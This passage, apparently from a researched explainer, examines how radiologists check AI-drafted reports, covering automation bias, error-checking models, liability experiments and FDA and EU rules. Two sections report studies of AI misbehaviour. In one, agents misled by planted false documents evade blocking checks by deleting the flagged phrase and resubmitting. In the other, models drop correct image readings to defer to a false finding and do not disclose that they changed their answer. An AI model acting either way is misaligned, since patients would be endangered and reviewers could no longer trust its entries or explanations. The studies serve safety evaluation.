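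Getting radiologists to disagree with the AI more often doesn't necessarily improve their readings. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both come from the same image. A radiologist who suspects a nodule and then finds it in the AI's draft may therefore become too sure of it. Having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the draft doesn't correct this mistake.

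Adding a full independent reading could use up much of the time an AI draft saves. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* compared four radiologists' reading times in a UK lung cancer screening trial. Their averages ranged from 7.0 to 12.4 minutes per scan when they read independently and from 6.2 to 8.6 minutes with a radiographer's findings beside the images. The average difference across the four was about two minutes. In the experiment by Acosta and colleagues, an AI draft saved about 2.3 minutes per chest CT. The two tasks differ, so the comparison is only approximate.

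Radiologists may not lose much accuracy by skipping the initial read without AI. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, cites several studies in which radiologists read faster and performed only slightly worse when detection software showed its results from the start rather than afterwards. But Michael Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice may protect radiologists in court.

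Radiologists can depart from the intended reading order without breaking any rule. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, the worklist showed which examinations the AI considered normal before anyone opened them. Some radiologists read all the "normal" ones in the AI viewer, then switched to other software for the rest. They did this because suspicious cases were easier to discuss when everyone had used the same viewer. A first reading is independent only if the worklist, the viewer and the reporting program all hide the AI's result until the radiologist has recorded an opinion.

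### Training, planted errors and speed limits

Pesapane and colleagues recommend training radiologists on common AI failures and on cases where radiologists and AI disagreed. Such training is more specific than a general warning about automation bias. For example, radiologists who know that a model tends to invent comparisons with earlier scans can check those sentences first. The training takes hours each year but adds no time to each report.

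Training probably won't be enough to keep radiologists checking. In Skitka's second experiment, it reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial with 44 doctors that Sánchez describes, found that wrong advice still did harm even though all the doctors had AI training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

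Planted test errors would measure how well radiologists check and give them practice. The software would add a known error to an occasional draft and tell the radiologist afterwards whether they caught it. This would also make errors less rare, which should help if the low-prevalence effect applies to proofreading. But measuring individual radiologists takes a long time. Even a radiologist who caught every planted error would need to see 59 flawed drafts to show a miss rate below 5%. At 50 reports a day and one planted error per 100 drafts, that would take about 118 working days.

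Planting errors in live reports is also risky. If the software fails to remove an error the radiologist missed, or sends out an unfinished draft as in CRICO's mammogram case, the hospital has deliberately put a false statement into a patient's record. Adding old scans, paired with flawed drafts, to the worklist would be safer, much as Evans and colleagues added 100 mammograms to ordinary screening work. The department would pay for the reading time but wouldn't endanger a current patient.

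A minimum delay could stop radiologists from signing a report within a few seconds of opening it. The closest test of this is the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, but participants there had little else to do, whereas a radiologist could spend the delay answering a message. The delay would also hold up safe reports on clear X-rays. Reviewing a sample of the fastest reports against the images seems more useful, because it would show whether speed is causing errors in that department.

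### When checks become routine clicks

Many radiologists would object that they would soon click through any added step without checking. The example of the physician who ticked "normal" for his patients' skin supports this objection, as does Skitka's finding that the word "Verify" on the screen made no clear difference. If the software made a radiologist confirm five high-risk statements on each X-ray, at three seconds each, the checks would take 15 seconds, about half of the 29 seconds that drafts saved at Northwestern. Clicking through all five without looking would take less time but have no benefit.

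The effort these measures require also makes them unpopular. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants tended to perform better when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system less. Forcing also seemed to be more helpful for people who enjoy demanding mental work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can add to mental load and reduce performance.

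This is a good argument against asking for confirmation of every sentence, but a weaker one against a few well-chosen questions. A department could ask them only about statements that are dangerous if false and quick to check, and only for patients at particular risk. Each question should also require an answer that the radiologist can't copy from the draft. "Is there a pneumothorax on the right, on the left or neither?" is better than "Confirm: no pneumothorax", especially if the draft stays hidden until the radiologist answers. Nobody seems to have tested this in radiology reporting.

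### One false "no pneumothorax"

In an invented case, a patient has a chest X-ray after a doctor places a tube in a large vein near the right lung. The procedure can puncture the lung, and the X-ray shows a thin rim of air at the top of the lung. The AI draft reads "Right central venous catheter in good position. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax," which is correct except for the last sentence.

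Labelling each sentence with its source wouldn't expose the error, because all three sentences come from the same model and would have the same label. If the software also highlights abnormal findings, it draws attention to the effusion on the other side of the chest.

A confirmation step might expose a missed pneumothorax, depending on how the step is designed. A radiologist can click a box marked "Confirm: no pneumothorax" without checking the image again. If the software also enlarges the tops of both lungs beside the box, the radiologist may notice the rim of air, even after missing it on the full image.

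If the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the draft report, the software can show a pneumothorax that the draft missed, but only if the radiologist saw it and wrote it down. If the radiologist notes only the catheter and the effusion, the software has no disagreement to show, so the first reading needs to include an explicit question about pneumothorax.

Suppose 100 radiologists read this X-ray and 85 would see the air without help. If they all recorded an opinion before seeing the draft, those 85 would disagree with it. If about a third of them then gave way, as in the mammography experiment, only about 56 would sign a correct report. Fewer would probably give way over visible air than over a mammogram category, but a radiologist who notices the disagreement may still sign the wrong report. The other 15 would agree with the draft, so they would have no warning. An enlarged view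 of the lung could help both groups by giving them a better look at the image.

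## Can software catch the errors that the radiologist misses?

Software can catch many errors that conflict with the rest of the report or the patient's record, such as a wrong side or a "normal" gallbladder in a patient who no longer has one. But checking the text alone cannot reveal that a finding reported as normal is false if the rest of the report is consistent with it. A model that also examines the images might catch the error, although there is little evidence for this. Nobody seems to have shown that signed reports contain fewer errors when radiologists use a checker.

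Unlike measures that rely on the radiologist, an automatic check takes none of their time until it raises an alarm. Such checks are fairly new in practice, and *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports* notes that tools for anything beyond spelling and grammar were not routinely available.

### Fixed rules

The simplest checker compares particular words or numbers and raises an alarm if they don't fit together. A department could write rules for errors like these:

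- **Side:** The doctor ordered an X-ray of the left knee, but the report describes the right knee.
- **Sex:** The report mentions a prostate, but the record lists the patient as female.
- **Removed organs:** The report describes a normal gallbladder, but surgeons have removed it.
- **Measurements:** A nodule measures 12 mm in the findings and 12 cm in the impression.

A rule about removed organs could have caught the "canned" gallbladder sentence in the 2011 case, if the hospital had recorded the operation from ten years earlier where the software could find it. Rules give the same result every time, and a radiologist can easily see why one raised an alarm. However, someone has to think of each error in advance, and correct reports often break simple rules. A report on a swollen left knee may mention the healthy right one for comparison, and a report on a transgender woman may mention her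 prostate.

Software checks for left-right errors can be unreliable. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Kathait and colleagues of 898 reports flagged for a possible left-right error. A commercial language-processing tool was right about only 36% of them. A newer generative AI system reached 97.4% accuracy using the text.

### Comparing the findings with the impression

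A language model can look for contradictions that nobody has written a rule for. It receives the report and a description of the errors to look for, and returns the suspicious passages with an explanation.

In an early test, Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 radiology reports and mixed these with 100 correct ones (RSNA, *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, 2024). GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists and 80.0% for less senior radiologists and residents.

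In the largest recent evaluation to use real errors, Wang and colleagues tested language models on the 95,582 reports from their audit in Kunming, 4.6% of which contained an error. They sorted the errors into five classes and chose Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for the full test. The table gives Qwen3's F1 score for each class. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

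| Class | Example | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The impression mentions a lung nodule that the findings don't describe | 0.89 |
| Inconsistency | The findings describe a fracture and the impression rules one out | 0.83 |
| Wrong side or orientation | A fracture of the right shin bone becomes one of the left | 0.94 |
| Wrong or stray words | A typing error turns "spot" into a meaningless word | 0.98 |
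| Other | 5 mm becomes 5 cm | 1.00 |

Overall, Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply about five false alarms per 1,000 reports. It did worst on inconsistencies, where it found 93% of the errors and only 75% of its alarms were correct. A retained template statement that contradicts the impression would belong to this class. A "No nodule" statement that contradicts another line in the findings doesn't fit neatly into any of the five classes.

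Other researchers should try to repeat this result, because it is surprisingly good. Qwen3's output matched the two senior radiologists' final verdict more closely (F1 of 0.94) than the radiologists' own verdicts had matched each other before they discussed their differences (0.79 on an equivalent measure). That is possible, since a joint verdict should be more reliable than either radiologist's own. But in a preliminary test on 10,000 of the reports, Qwen3's accuracy was only 0.96. If 4.6% of those reports also contained errors, a program that never flagged an error would have had an accuracy of 0.95.

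Qwen3 also did well on 44,839 reports from a second hospital. Its balanced accuracy, which gives rare errors as much weight as common ones, was 0.94 there and 0.98 at the first hospital. The test was only partly independent, because the second hospital belongs to the same university and the same two radiologists checked its reports.

Wang and colleagues ran the model on old reports, and no radiologist used its alarms to correct one, so they did not measure any effect on final reports. On the 300 faulty reports that three radiologists also checked, Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors in about six seconds per report, compared with 45% to 67% in about a minute for the radiologists. Every one of these reports contained an error, so the comparison does not measure false alarms.

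Other models have done much worse. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 1,024 reports. GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% and Llama 3.3 54.0%. GPT-4.1 detected only about half of the wrong locations in MRI reports, and a third of the physically impossible findings, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. Both models were more than a year old when the study appeared, and the researchers used a basic prompt without examples. They also didn't test the models on correct reports, so the false alarm rates are unknown.

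Errors from ordinary work may be a fairer test than planted ones. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected errors that radiologists in Wenzhou had made in practice. In a set of 100 faulty and 100 correct reports, DeepSeek-R1 found 83% of the errors, about the same as radiologists, with a false-positive rate of 3%. It found 28 of 29 wrong locations but only 10 of 19 wrongly added statements, a category that probably includes most leftover template sentences. In a larger set, it found 81% of such additions. The researchers had used DeepSeek-R1 to help find errors for the answer key, which may have raised its scores.

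### When the whole report repeats the error

A text checker would miss the forgotten adrenal line in the invented chest CT, even with a better language model, because nothing else in the report contradicts the line. A human auditor would miss it for the same reason.

The studies of text checkers exclude such errors. Zhou and colleagues started with 4,480 reports that radiologists had modified. They removed misdiagnoses, disputed cases, and reports whose errors could be verified only by looking at the images again, which left 1,363. The 83% detection rate therefore applies only to the errors that suit a text checker.

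In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall et al., 2025), GPT-4o could judge from a resident's breast imaging draft alone whether the BI-RADS category fitted the description, and it agreed with senior radiologists in 90.4% of cases. To detect findings that the resident had missed, it also needed the senior radiologist's final report. A department that already had this report for every patient would have little need for the AI check.

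A third kind of checker uses the images as its second source. A vision-language model can check each sentence of the report against the scan. Or an image model can read the scan without seeing the report, and ordinary software can then compare its findings with the report. Either could in principle find the adrenal lump.

*Clinical AI in Radiology* describes a study in which models given both the chest X-ray and the report detected planted errors better than models given only the text. Kathait and colleagues raised accuracy on left-right errors from 97.4% to 98.3% by adding questions about the image. If both figures refer to all 898 reports, that is about eight more correct answers. The gain may be small because most left-right errors can be detected from the text alone. Testing models on false "normal" sentences would better show what the images add.

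An image checker also has to read scans about as well as a model that drafts reports, and it runs the same risk of missing a faint abnormality. It also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it checks 20 independent sentences per report and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones, it will raise at least one false alarm on 64% of correct reports. To reduce that to 5% of correct reports, it could wrongly flag only about one true sentence in 400.

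### Why most alarms can be false

A checker can classify most reports correctly and still raise mostly false alarms, because few reports contain an error. If 2% of 1,000 reports contain one, a checker with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 17 of the 20 reports with errors and 49 of the 980 without.

1. Of the 20 faulty reports, it flags 17 and misses 3.
2. Of the 980 correct reports, it wrongly flags 5%, or 49.
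3. It therefore raises 66 alarms, of which 17, or about one in four, are right.

If a radiologist needs a minute to examine each alarm, finding one error takes nearly four minutes. That may be worth the time if the report names the wrong side of the body before an operation, but not if it has a misplaced comma.

The next table shows what happens when one of the starting values changes.

| Faulty reports per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
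|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 95% | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| 20 | 100% | 95% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 20 | 85% | 99% | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| 140 | 85% | 95% | 119 | 43 | 73% |

Reducing false alarms on correct reports greatly raises the share of alarms that are right, and so does using the checker earlier, on drafts that still contain many errors. Finding every error barely changes that share.

Results on real reports show the same pattern. *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 detected 84% to 89% of planted errors, depending on the type. But when the researchers ran it on 10,000 head CT reports that doctors considered free of errors, only 5% of the errors it flagged were real. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) describes an attempt to improve on this with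 1,000 reports from the same American database. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 800 Chinese emergency reports before their final review. Some counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Checker | Reports | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10,000 finished head CT reports | 96 | about 1,800 | 5% |
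| o3, one step | 1,000 finished reports | 12 | 179 | 6% |
| o3, separate verification | The same 1,000 reports | 14 | 74 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 800 emergency reports before final review | 117 | about 90 | 57% |
| Qwen3 (Wang and colleagues) | 95,582 reports | about 4,390 | about 490 | 90% |

The 800 emergency reports contained at least 117 errors, so DeepSeek-R1 had far more to find. That doesn't explain Qwen3's result, because only 4.6% of the reports it checked contained an error. Qwen3 raised false alarms on about 0.5% of correct reports, compared with about 18% for GPT-4. Qwen3 is newer, and Wang and colleagues counted formatting and typing errors, which are easier to recognise. The studies also define errors differently, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

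The multipass system reduced false alarms by dividing the work into steps. A small, cheap model first extracted the findings and impression. OpenAI's o3 then listed possible errors and, in a separate step, rechecked each one in the context of the whole report. Nobody searched the unflagged reports for errors, so the share of errors that the system missed is unknown.

In one of the false alarms that this second look removed, a report described "normal morphology" of the liver and, later, numerous liver lesions. The reviewers saw no contradiction, since a liver can have a normal overall shape and still contain lesions. But a template's "Liver normal" left beside a dictated lesion looks very similar. A checker that learns to ignore the first pair may also ignore the second, so fewer false alarms could mean more missed template errors.

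### Rules and a language model together

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model adds anything to fixed rules. Six AI agents (language models that can look things up and make entries through other software) wrote radiology-related documents for the test, such as a summary of who had been told about an urgent finding. The study didn't use radiologists' reports.

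The researchers invented 48 cases. For 43 of them they made a second version, in which one outside document contained a plausible false statement. In one case, a letter from another hospital put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Every agent worked through all 91 versions with each of three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 attempts. The software checked entries before an agent could save them, and the agent could revise a blocked entry.

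| Protection | Attempts with a serious error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system checks | 19.4% | n/a |
| Plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% | 71 of 196 (36%) |
| Plus rules and a language model | 13.2% | 191 of 595 (32%) |

In one case, a CT unexpectedly showed a blood clot in the lung, and nobody had yet told the patient's doctor. The agent added a finding from the previous day's X-ray and marked it as communicated, which could have led readers to think the doctor already knew the CT result. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination.

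The two checks together prevented about a third of the serious errors. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance, but the further reduction from the language model probably isn't (95% confidence interval, 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points). Even with both checks, 17.4% of the attempts with a misleading document ended in a serious error. Agents usually opened that document whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of their false written statements in these cases cited it as the source. A rule can confirm that the letter exists and concerns the right patient, but it can't confirm that the letter gives the correct side.

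About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. This did little harm in the simulation, because an agent can rewrite an entry without getting tired or annoyed, but a radiologist would face about two unnecessary interruptions for every useful one. Half of the unnecessary blocks in the rules-only condition came from a single rule, which rejected any status claim that no other rule covered. A hospital that counted alarms by rule could quickly find and rewrite such a rule.

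A serious error still remained in 24% of the attempts with at least one justified block, for example because the agent deleted the phrase that had triggered the block and submitted the misleading content again. A hurried radiologist could similarly change "left" to "right" in the impression to match the findings when the findings had the wrong side.

### Checkers that agree with the draft

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft. Suppose 100 drafts each omit a nodule. A checker that finds 80% of nodules would catch 80 of the omissions if its misses were unrelated to the drafting model's. But the drafts probably omitted the faintest nodules, which the checker is likely to miss too. If a company uses the same image model for both jobs, the checker might catch almost none.

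Eminovic and colleagues ran a small test of whether a different checker helps. Their usual checker, Gemma, was also one of the six agents, so it checked its own work in some attempts. They repeated the experiment for Gemma and one other agent, using a larger model from another company as the checker. Serious errors did not fall further, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The remaining errors may have come from documents that would have misled either checker.

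A checker can also read the image correctly and then defer to an incorrect report. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Each model answered first from the image alone, then again after receiving a false finding, either from an image-analysis tool or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist.

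The most advanced of the four models initially answered 13 of the questions correctly. It changed its correct answer in 10 of those 13 cases when the false finding was attributed to a radiologist, but in only one when it was attributed to the tool. The least advanced model changed its correct answer in more than 80% of cases with either source.

This pilot study had few cases and can't show that the word "radiologist" made the difference. The radiologist's claim appeared as ordinary text in the conversation, whereas the tool's result was data that the model had to request. In some cases the model didn't request it and so never received the false finding, but the researchers still counted the model as having resisted it. Roy and colleagues propose separating the effect of the source from that of the format by presenting each source in both ways.

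The combined effect is already a concern for a report checker, because its input is text that appears to come from a radiologist. The models' explanations wouldn't reveal the problem. In one case, the most advanced model first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally curved. After the false claim, it described a loss of that curve "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist" and did not mention that it had changed its answer.

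A safer design would have the model read the scan before it receives the report, save that answer, and use separate software to compare the answer with the report. The model would not be able to revise its answer, because these models changed answers they had already given. This would keep the report from influencing the model's answer, but the model could still miss the same abnormality as the draft.

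### Do radiologists proofread less when software checks the report?

Nobody seems to have measured whether radiologists become less careful when software checks their reports. The studies of report checkers either compare the software with radiologists who work separately from it or count errors in old reports. Researchers would have to observe radiologists with and without a checker to find out.

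In the mammography experiments, readers missed more cancers when the AI had not marked them. A text checker probably has some similar effect, because a report without alarms is like a mammogram without marks. Radiologists may take the absence of an alarm to mean that the report is correct, when it only means that the checker found no contradiction.

This could cancel the benefit. Suppose that a set of drafts contains 100 errors visible in the text and 100 visible only on the images, that radiologists normally correct 60% of each kind, and that a text checker catches 85% of the text errors they leave.

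| | Text errors left | Image errors left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Checker, radiologists equally careful | 6 | 40 | 46 |
| Checker, radiologists correct only 30% | about 11 | 70 | about 81 |

In the last row, about as many errors remain as without a checker, but most of them are now the kind that later readers can't find by proofreading. The drop from 60% to 30% is deliberately large. If the drop were only to 50%, about 58 errors would remain, still well below 80.

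A department could limit the risk by running the checker only after the radiologist has finished proofreading, and by never displaying a message such as "No errors found". Radiologists would still know that the check was coming, so this approach also needs testing. A trial could randomly assign reporting sessions to run with or without the checker, and experts could then compare a sample of the signed reports with the images. If the researchers counted only contradictions in the text, even the department in the last row would appear to have improved.

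## Who is responsible for an error in a draft, and how is its use supervised?

A radiologist who signs a report takes responsibility for every sentence in it, including any that software wrote, although a hospital or software company may share legal liability. Regulators also rely on the radiologist's review, but a signature doesn't show how careful that review was, so a department that uses drafts has to measure how carefully its radiologists check them.

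### What a signature means

Signing turns a draft into the radiologist's professional opinion. The referring doctor usually can't tell which sentences came from a template or a model, and acts on all of them as the radiologist's own.

The radiologist who signed the report is an obvious person to sue, but the signature doesn't settle whether they are liable. In a typical negligence claim, the patient has to show that the radiologist took less care than a competent colleague would have, and that this caused harm. A claim over the false gallbladder sentence in the 2011 ultrasound report would probably fail on the second point, because the sentence doesn't seem to have changed the patient's treatment.

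Doctors often bear responsibility in malpractice cases involving AI, but hospitals can be liable too, according to AJMC (2026). The case against a hospital seems strongest when the fault lies in a setting or a template, as in CRICO's invented mammogram case, where the system sent out a normal result before anyone had signed the report. Software companies may be harder to hold liable. Brian Sheppard, a Seton Hall University law professor who studies malpractice, told AJMC he suspects they will be better able to protect themselves.

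Companies already say the physician is responsible. When a2z Radiology AI announced European certification of its CT drafting software in November 2026, it said that the physician independently reviews the complete scan and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

This arrangement protects patients only if the radiologist does the review. A radiologist who clicks "sign" after eight seconds, as happened with some AI-drafted reports on normal chest X-rays, leaves the same signature as one who searches the image for two minutes. If the radiologist misses a nodule, the signature may help the patient win compensation, but it doesn't prevent the delay in diagnosis.

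### How mock jurors judged a missed brain bleed

People acting as jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The study was co-written by Sheppard and Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment on whether AI results stay on record.

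The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted a CT scan to rule out a brain bleed before giving a drug that could make one worse (AJMC, 2026, podcast summary). The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI result, and wrongly found no bleed both times.

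Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-percentage-point difference is about 11 to 33 points. Penn State says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after one reading, but the increase from 53% to nearly 75% is about 40%.

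The experiment doesn't show that the order of reading made the difference. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for looking twice, and a third version with two readings after the AI result could have tested this. They also judged a written summary, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Still, most malpractice cases settle out of court, so experiments like this one are among the few ways to study the question.

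Bernstein told AJMC that practices have to weigh the lower legal risk against the extra reading time. In this experiment, however, the legal benefit came entirely from cases in which the second reading reached the same wrong answer and so did not help the patient.

### Why agreeing with AI can feel safer

The AI was right in this case, so the result doesn't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who signed a faulty draft. An earlier experiment by the same team included a closer case, in which both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, much as a radiologist might sign a draft that left it out. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half of the participants sided with the patient. When they also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third did.

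Information about the AI's errors therefore helped the radiologist. One could argue that it should count against them, because radiologists who know that a program misses bleeds have more reason to check its negative results. Bernstein suggested to AJMC that people may have "magical thinking" about AI and believe it is more accurate than it is. This could explain why they judge radiologists more harshly for missing something after contradicting the AI. Learning the AI's error rates may correct that belief.

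Participants in the earlier work were also less likely to find the radiologist liable when the radiologist had agreed with the AI than when the two had disagreed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that this gives radiologists an incentive not to disagree with the AI, and that patients then suffer unnecessary tests and anxiety.

With drafted reports, this incentive would probably affect invented findings most. Suppose a draft mentions a lung nodule that the radiologist believes is a blood vessel. Deleting the nodule could look very bad in court if it turns out to be cancer, while leaving it in means another scan for the patient. If the draft instead calls the lungs clear and the radiologist sees a faint shadow, adding the shadow probably carries less legal risk. Fear of lawsuits could therefore make radiologists worse at removing false alarms, an AI error that experienced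 readers otherwise seem to handle fairly well.

### How the FDA treats drafting software

In the United States, the rules depend largely on whether the software analyses the image. A 2016 law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software has to meet four conditions:

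1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for those recommendations independently, without relying primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, applies these conditions to radiology. The software in the first row of the table doesn't meet the third condition because it gives a specific diagnosis instead of options. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

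| What the software does | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Summarises the radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to review and finalise | Doesn't intend to enforce device requirements |
| Does the same, but also analyses the image to write findings or take measurements | Oversees it as a device |
| Does the same as the first, but uses information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources | Oversees it as a device |
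| Uses the radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs an urgent transfer | Oversees it as a device |

The last row shows that software can need oversight even if it works only from text. Faruq and Deoras explain that automation bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information.

The lighter treatment in the first row makes sense if the radiologist can check the summary against the findings. But this check doesn't catch errors in the findings themselves, such as the forgotten adrenal line in the invented chest CT. The impression matched the findings in that case, so the independent review condition would not have prevented the error.

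Bill Lotter, a researcher at Harvard Medical School and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, sees two use cases in the FDA's 2026 guidance as a reversal of the agency's 2022 position (Carey, *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*). The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) instead emphasises that any function that analyses images to produce diagnostic recommendations remains subject to oversight. Both can be right if the FDA has relaxed its approach to text while keeping its rule on images.

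### What First Read's breakthrough designation establishes

First Read, Aidoc's system for drafting chest X-ray reports, falls on the stricter side of this line because it analyses images. The breakthrough designation of June 2026 gives the company more contact with the FDA and priority when the agency reviews its application, but doesn't permit it to sell the system. FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* states that designated devices must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness.

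The FDA decides on a Breakthrough Device designation before it judges whether a device works well enough for the market. According to NIH's *Breakthrough Device Designation Requests* (2023), the agency looks for a "reasonable expectation" of benefit, and companies can support their request with preliminary studies or design documents. By 30 June 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations, and 210 of the devices (16%) had received marketing authorisation. Many of the others may still be in development, so the 16% is not a success rate.

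Aidoc describes First Read as a broad analysis of chest X-rays, but a footnote to its announcement limits the designation to four life-threatening findings. The designation may not cover the many other statements a draft can contain, such as "No rib fracture". It also does not confirm the accuracy results that Aidoc published later in the year.

Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that Cognita, a company owned by the large practice Radiology Partners, received a designation in March for a system like First Read. The FDA had authorised none of these tools by June, but some practices were already using them in research studies approved by ethics boards. Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

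In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another designation for an investigational drafting system. In the company's own tests, the drafts contained an average, across 14 types of finding, of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working without AI had missed. This is promising, but it doesn't show how many of these missed abnormalities a radiologist would have accepted from the draft, or how many abnormalities the radiologist found that the draft left out.

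Regulators will have difficulty testing drafts because one report can contain many kinds of claim. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every possible finding separately would be infeasible. False alarms also add up across findings. If software looks for 182 independent findings with 99.5% specificity for each, about 60% of normal scans will receive at least one false finding. A correct finding can also include a wrong detail. Amy Hong, who led the studies of chest X-ray drafts described earlier and has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that the models are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

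### European rules and professional guidance

a2z Radiology AI can already sell software in the European Union that helps draft CT reports. The software detects 182 findings and is certified under the EU's medical device rules, but it isn't commercially available in the United States. The company tested each finding against criteria set in advance. The software outputs a list of findings, which the hospital's reporting system can turn into draft text. If the reporting system fills the remaining headings with default normal text, the draft will describe an abnormality that the software missed as normal. Tests of the list alone would not show how often radiologists notice this error.

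Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on a system too much, which the Act calls automation bias, and to disregard or override its output.

These duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, made the change. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, which would have kept them mostly under the existing device rules. Some products may have even longer under the Act's grace period for systems already on the market, whose scope the amendment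 clarifies, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Training about automation bias prevented only some of the errors in Skitka's second experiment, so it is unclear how much a legal duty to support awareness of this bias will achieve. A company would probably achieve more by showing users examples of findings its model tends to omit than by only adding a warning to its manual.

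Radiology societies' guidance covers other parts of the problem. The joint statement by Geis and colleagues warns about automation bias, and the Canadian position statement recommends that radiologists approve templates before use. Hospitals still have to decide who may use which tool. For instance, FDA oversight of a product wouldn't stop a radiologist from pasting findings into a general chatbot, as some apparently already do.

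### Checking signed reports against the images

Blinded peer review is the most direct way to supervise the use of drafts. A second radiologist checks a random sample of reports against the images without knowing which reports began as drafts. The reviewer should read the images before opening the report, because a signed report can influence a reader as a draft can.

Small samples make this method slow to reveal problems. Suppose 1% of drafted reports contain a significant error and a department reviews 83 of them a month, or about 1,000 a year. If a software update doubles the error rate to 2%, the reviewers will find no errors in nearly one month out of five, even if they never overlook one. In practice, they will also miss some of the faint abnormalities that the first radiologist missed.

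Reviewers need the original draft to tell its errors from the radiologist's. But Bernstein and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment suggests that radiologists may be less willing to disagree with a draft that stays in the patient's file. A hospital could store drafts in a separate quality database, though local law would determine whether a court could still demand them.

Corrections after signing are easier to count, but they are too rare to give an early warning. Northwestern had 16 corrections without drafts and 17 with them, so few that the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without them. An increase can even be a good sign if colleagues have started to report mistakes they used to ignore. A department would learn more by recording whether each corrected sentence came from the radiologist, a template or an AI draft.

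### What edits and signing times can show

A high share of drafts signed unedited can mean that the drafts are good or that radiologists barely check them. In this invented example, two departments each sign 700 of 1,000 drafts without a change:

| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts without a factual error | 750 | 550 |
| Drafts signed unedited | 700 | 700 |
| Faulty drafts signed unedited | Possibly none | At least 150 |

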